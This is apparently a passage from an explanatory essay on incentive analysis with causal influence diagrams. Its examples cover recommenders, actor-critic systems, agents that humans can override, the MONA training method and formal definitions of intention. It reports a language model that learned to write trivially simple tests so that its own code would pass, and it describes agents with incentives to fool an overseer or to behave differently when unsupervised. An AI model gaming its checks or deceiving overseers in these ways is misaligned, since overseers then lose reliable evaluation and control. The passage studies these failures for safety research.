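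| Data behind the click model | Predicted clicks on angry posts, if they change opinions | Predicted clicks on angry posts, if they don't | Does the choice of posts depend on how opinions change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All clicks by past users | 55% (shows angry posts) | 40% (shows calm posts) | yes |
| Clicks on posts offered individually | 40% (shows calm posts) | 40% (shows calm posts) | no |

In the first row, the mechanism for later opinions affects the mechanism for predicted clicks, which affects the recommender's decision rule. The influence diagram doesn't show this chain. The decision and the utility are also the same in both rows, so checking the labels would not reveal the problem.

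Everitt and colleagues warn that the model must predict what the original user would click, and they suggest training it on posts offered individually. Their conclusion holds for the design they describe, but their diagram fits the other design equally well.

Kenton and colleagues say that the system in the first row can be interpreted as influencing people in a goal-directed way. That is a strong claim if the click model stays fixed, because making today's user angrier does not raise any of the predictions. The recommender shows angry posts because earlier users clicked on them after their opinions had changed. But if the company keeps refitting the click model to the recommender's own users, posts that change people in ways that make them click more get higher predictions in the next round. The recommender and the click model together then come to favour such posts, and it makes little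 difference to the user which of the two is responsible.

Users' opinions can change even with a clean click model. If users with unchanged opinions clicked on 60 per cent of angry posts, the system in the second row would show them angry posts too, and their opinions would change as a side effect.

### An actor drawn as part of the surroundings

In the recommender example the labels were right and a link was missing. In the actor-critic system, one wrong label is enough to hide what the system does. The critic's list of predictions (Q) has one entry for each action, and the actor's choice (A) affects the reward (R) through the state (S). As before, the actor's utility is Y, the prediction for the chosen action, and the critic's is W = −(R − Y)²:

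```
Q → Y → W    A → Y    A → S → R → W
```

According to Kenton and colleagues, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, questioned incentive analysis in 2019 because of a plausible way of drawing this system. The critic learns to make good predictions, so Q is a decision. The actor just takes the action with the highest prediction, so a modeller might treat it as machinery and label A a chance variable. Q's only path to the utility is then Q → Y → W. The state and the reward are not on that path, so under this analysis the system has no reason to influence either, even though people build such systems to get reward.

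There is no arrow from Q to A because the actor depends on the critic at the level of their rules. When the critic's rule for predicting changes, so does the actor's rule for choosing. Labelling A a chance variable treats the actor's rule as a fixed fact about the world, like how slippery the ice is.

Kenton and colleagues' algorithms label A correctly, because the actor adapts to the critic for the sake of Y. But even with correct labels, if we apply the criterion to one agent at a time, the actor's path is A → Y and the critic's is Q → Y → W, so the state and the reward are again on neither path. Kenton and colleagues say the criterion can't be used here because it is for a single agent, and they call for a concept of incentives that captures the influence two agents exert jointly.

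The coarser diagram from an earlier section, which leaves out the critic and makes the reward the actor's utility, gives the expected answer:

| Diagram | Decisions | Paths to each agent's own utility | Reason to influence state and reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor labelled as chance | Q | Q → Y → W | none found |
| Two agents, taken one at a time | Q, A | Q → Y → W and A → Y | none found |
| One agent, critic left out | A | A → S → R | yes, both |

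The one-agent diagram leads to the better conclusion, and Kenton and colleagues consider it accurate, though less detailed. But it has no variable for the critic, so it can't show what would happen if somebody tampered with the critic's predictions.

The first diagram also hides the fact that the critic could gain by influencing the actor. Suppose a safe action always earns 3, and a risky one earns 0 or 10 with equal probability. An accurate critic predicts 3 for the safe action and 5 for the risky one, so the actor takes the risky action. The critic's prediction is then off by 5 every time, and W is −25. If the critic instead predicted 2 for the risky action, the actor would play safe, the prediction of 3 would be correct, and W would be 0. Ordinary training doesn't encourage this, because it fits the critic's predictions to rewards that have already occurred. But a critic that learned how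 the actor reacts to its predictions would have an incentive to steer the actor, much as Ada steers Ben by always shopping at the north market.

### An agent that people can override

In Langlois and Everitt's (2021) *modified-action Markov decision processes*, a human can override each of an agent's decisions. Kenton and colleagues represent the agent's choice as D, the action carried out as X, and the resulting state as S, with arrows D → X → S. When the agent chooses, it doesn't know whether the human will override it, but readers of Langlois and Everitt's own diagram could think it does, for reasons given in an earlier section.

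The two readings lead to different views of what the agent is up to. Imagine a delivery robot that can take a short corridor, worth 10, or a long one, worth 6. In 60 per cent of runs, somebody is standing in the short corridor and turns the robot back, which leaves it with 2. If the robot knows only how often this happens, the short corridor is worth

```
0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2
```

so it always goes the long way. If it could see beforehand whether somebody would turn it back, it would take the short corridor whenever the coast was clear and average 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.6.

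An analyst who misreads the diagram would expect the second robot, which uses the corridor only when nobody will stop it and so appears to behave differently when unsupervised. The real robot can't do this and responds only to how common overrides are. If people turned it back in only 20 per cent of runs, the short corridor would be worth 8.4, and the robot would take it every time.

Everitt and colleagues call this kind of dependence within a single run a *response incentive*. A variable has one if every optimal policy responds to it. The override has a response incentive on the wrong reading but not in Kenton and colleagues' diagram, because no arrow there leads from an override to the decision it overrides.

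The correct diagram can also be misread. X lies on the path from the robot's choice to its utility, so the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on the action carried out. This means only that the robot's choices affect its utility through the actions that follow, not that the robot wants to resist being overridden. In this example, the robot cannot affect whether a person is standing in the corridor. If an earlier action could lure the person away, the person's presence would lie on a path from that action to the utility, and the robot might have a worrying incentive to control whether the person is there.

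### When one can trust the analysis

Kenton and colleagues say the graphical criterion can be relied on only if no mechanism except a decision rule has an incoming arrow from another mechanism. The criterion follows influence along the arrows between ordinary variables and treats everything else as fixed. If one of the fixed parts depends on another, influence can travel by a route that isn't in the diagram.

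The recommender whose click model is fitted to past users violates the condition because the mechanism for predicted clicks responds to how opinions change. The actor-critic diagram that labels the actor as chance also violates it, because the actor's rule responds to the critic's. The two-agent diagram meets the condition, but the criterion still fails to find the joint influence, so the condition is enough only when there is one agent. A conclusion may still be right when the condition is violated, but the analyst needs some other reason to believe it.

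Kenton and colleagues consider the condition reasonable in many cases because researchers often assume that mechanisms are independent. That assumption is fair for ice and gravity but less reliable for AI systems, whose designers increasingly use one trained component to reward another. A reward model fitted to people's ratings responds to whatever shapes those ratings, as the click model did. Kenton and colleagues suggest that mechanised graphs might allow a version of the analysis that handles such links, but they leave this to future work.

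A more recent use of the criterion shows what is at stake. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to train AI systems that take several steps, so that they don't learn to prepare the ground for cheating later. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards each action for everything that follows. Their method rewards it only for its immediate result and for an overseer's approval, which is the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be:

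```
ordinary training:   reward now + all later rewards
their method:        reward now + overseer's approval now
```

In the second diagram, no path runs from an action through later states to that action's utility. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent then has no instrumental control incentive on later states or rewards. The agent still has such an incentive on the approval, so it may try to fool the overseer.

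In one experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code that had to pass them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but so simple that almost any code would pass. With the new method, it scored lower on its own tests but did better on good tests that the experimenters had held back.

This depends on the overseer not using the actual outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues found that cheating over several steps could return when approval depended on later outcomes, which puts later states back on a path to the utility. A subtler version of the problem would leave the diagram unchanged. Suppose the overseer never looks at the outcome of the current task but has learned from thousands of earlier tasks which steps tend to lead to high reward. If simple tests led to high scores in the past, the overseer will approve of simple tests.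 The overseer then functions as a critic, and the agent that follows its approval functions as the actor. The diagram would still show no incentive for the agent to influence later rewards, even though the agent and overseer together would be pursuing them.

Farquhar and colleagues add that a model may still cheat after the incentive to do so is removed from its training. If developers have given the model a character of its own, it may pursue plans that this training never rewarded. The utility variable in the diagram would then misstate what the model is trying to do, even if it correctly describes what the training rewards.

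### Labels and intentions

Lawyers and ethicists usually want to know what an agent intended, which is narrower than what it had reason to influence. Formal definitions of intention exist, but they assume that someone has already labelled the decision and utility variables.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, assume a utility function, a probability distribution for the agent's beliefs, and a special "action variable" whose values are the actions open to the agent. On their definition, an agent intended an action if there was at least one alternative and none had a higher expected utility. An epileptic does not intend a seizure, because there was no alternative. For somebody who obeys a gunman, they say the answer depends on the model. The person intended to obey if "refuse and die" is among the possible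 actions, but not otherwise. The stone that scored as goal-directed under MEG raised the same difficulty, since its score came from options that a modeller had given it.

Their test for outcomes is whether the agent would still have had a reason to act if the outcome had been settled regardless of the action. The answer can depend on which alternatives one compares. In one of their examples, the philanthropist Daniel gains 1 unit of utility for each school or clinic he supports and loses 1 unit for running any programme. Programme 1 supports 5 schools and 4 clinics, for a utility of 8, and Programme 2 supports 2 schools and 5 clinics, for a utility of 6, so he picks Programme 1.

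If the 5 schools were guaranteed anyway, programme 2 would be worth 5 + 5 − 1 = 9, so he would switch. If the 4 clinics were guaranteed, programme 2 would be worth only 5 and doing nothing would be worth 4, so he would stay with programme 1. The test therefore implies that he meant to help only schools, though he cares about both equally. If we compare programme 1 only with doing nothing, he would still choose it if either the schools or the clinics were guaranteed, but not if both were, so the test gives the sensible answer that he intended to help both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner let the modeller choose the comparison, which is one more input that the behaviour doesn't determine.

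Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, build on this definition using influence diagrams, which label decisions and utilities explicitly. An agent intentionally causes a set of outcomes if some alternative would have been at least as good with those outcomes guaranteed, and no smaller set has this property. It also intentionally causes each outcome in such a set. They prove that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome of X only if a directed path runs from its decision through X to a utility. This is also the criterion for an instrumental control incentive, so a wrong label that leads us to attach an incentive to the wrong variable can lead us to do the same with an intention.

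Consider the firm that cut its price. Suppose the cut costs it 10 in revenue from existing customers and brings in new customers worth 15. The rival has to match the new price and loses money. The regulator can label the rival's losses a chance variable that affects nothing else, or a utility worth 20 to the firm:

| | Losses labelled chance | Losses labelled utility |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the price | 5 | 25 |
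| Keep the price, new customers guaranteed | 15 | 15 |
| Keep the price, rival's losses guaranteed | 0 | 20 |
| Keep the price, both guaranteed | 15 | 35 |
| What the firm intended | to win customers | to win customers and hurt the rival |

In the first column, the new customers alone would have made the price cut unnecessary. In the second, neither outcome alone would have made it unnecessary, so both were part of the reason for it. The firm's price, its sales and the rival's accounts are the same in both columns, so whether the regulator accuses the firm of trying to harm a competitor depends only on the label.

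Some changes of label leave the firm's intention the same. Suppose the firm cares about the rival's losses only because they will drive the rival out and earn the firm 20 in later profits. The losses are then a chance variable that leads to a utility, the numbers are the same as in the second column, and the firm still intended the losses. Vassend's procedure would distinguish the two cases if the firm answered honestly about what the losses add once the later profits are known. A regulator who only needs to prove intent doesn't have to settle which case applies. An outcome can also be labelled a utility without being intended. If the rival's losses were worth only 4 to the firm, cutting the price would be worth 9, new customers alone would again be enough to make the cut unnecessary, and the losses would be a welcome side effect under the definition.

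Ward and colleagues also offer a version of their definition that doesn't need the utility label. An experimenter guarantees an outcome and watches whether the agent changes its policy. They prove that this version agrees with their main definition if the agent always acts optimally after such changes and switches policy only when the new one is strictly better. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the CoinRun agent, it still ran to the end of the level, so it had not been going there to get the coin. Agents trained with coins in many different places did change course.

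The experimenter still has to guarantee the outcome without changing anything else that matters to the agent, which is hard with a language model. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, GPT-4 refused. Taken at face value, the test implies that GPT-4 translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. They also suggest that it may have recognised this from the start, and that the new wording made it give more weight to avoiding harm than to being helpful. A fairer test would guarantee that the user had the knowledge without naming the explosive, for instance by telling GPT-4 that the user had already read the text in English.
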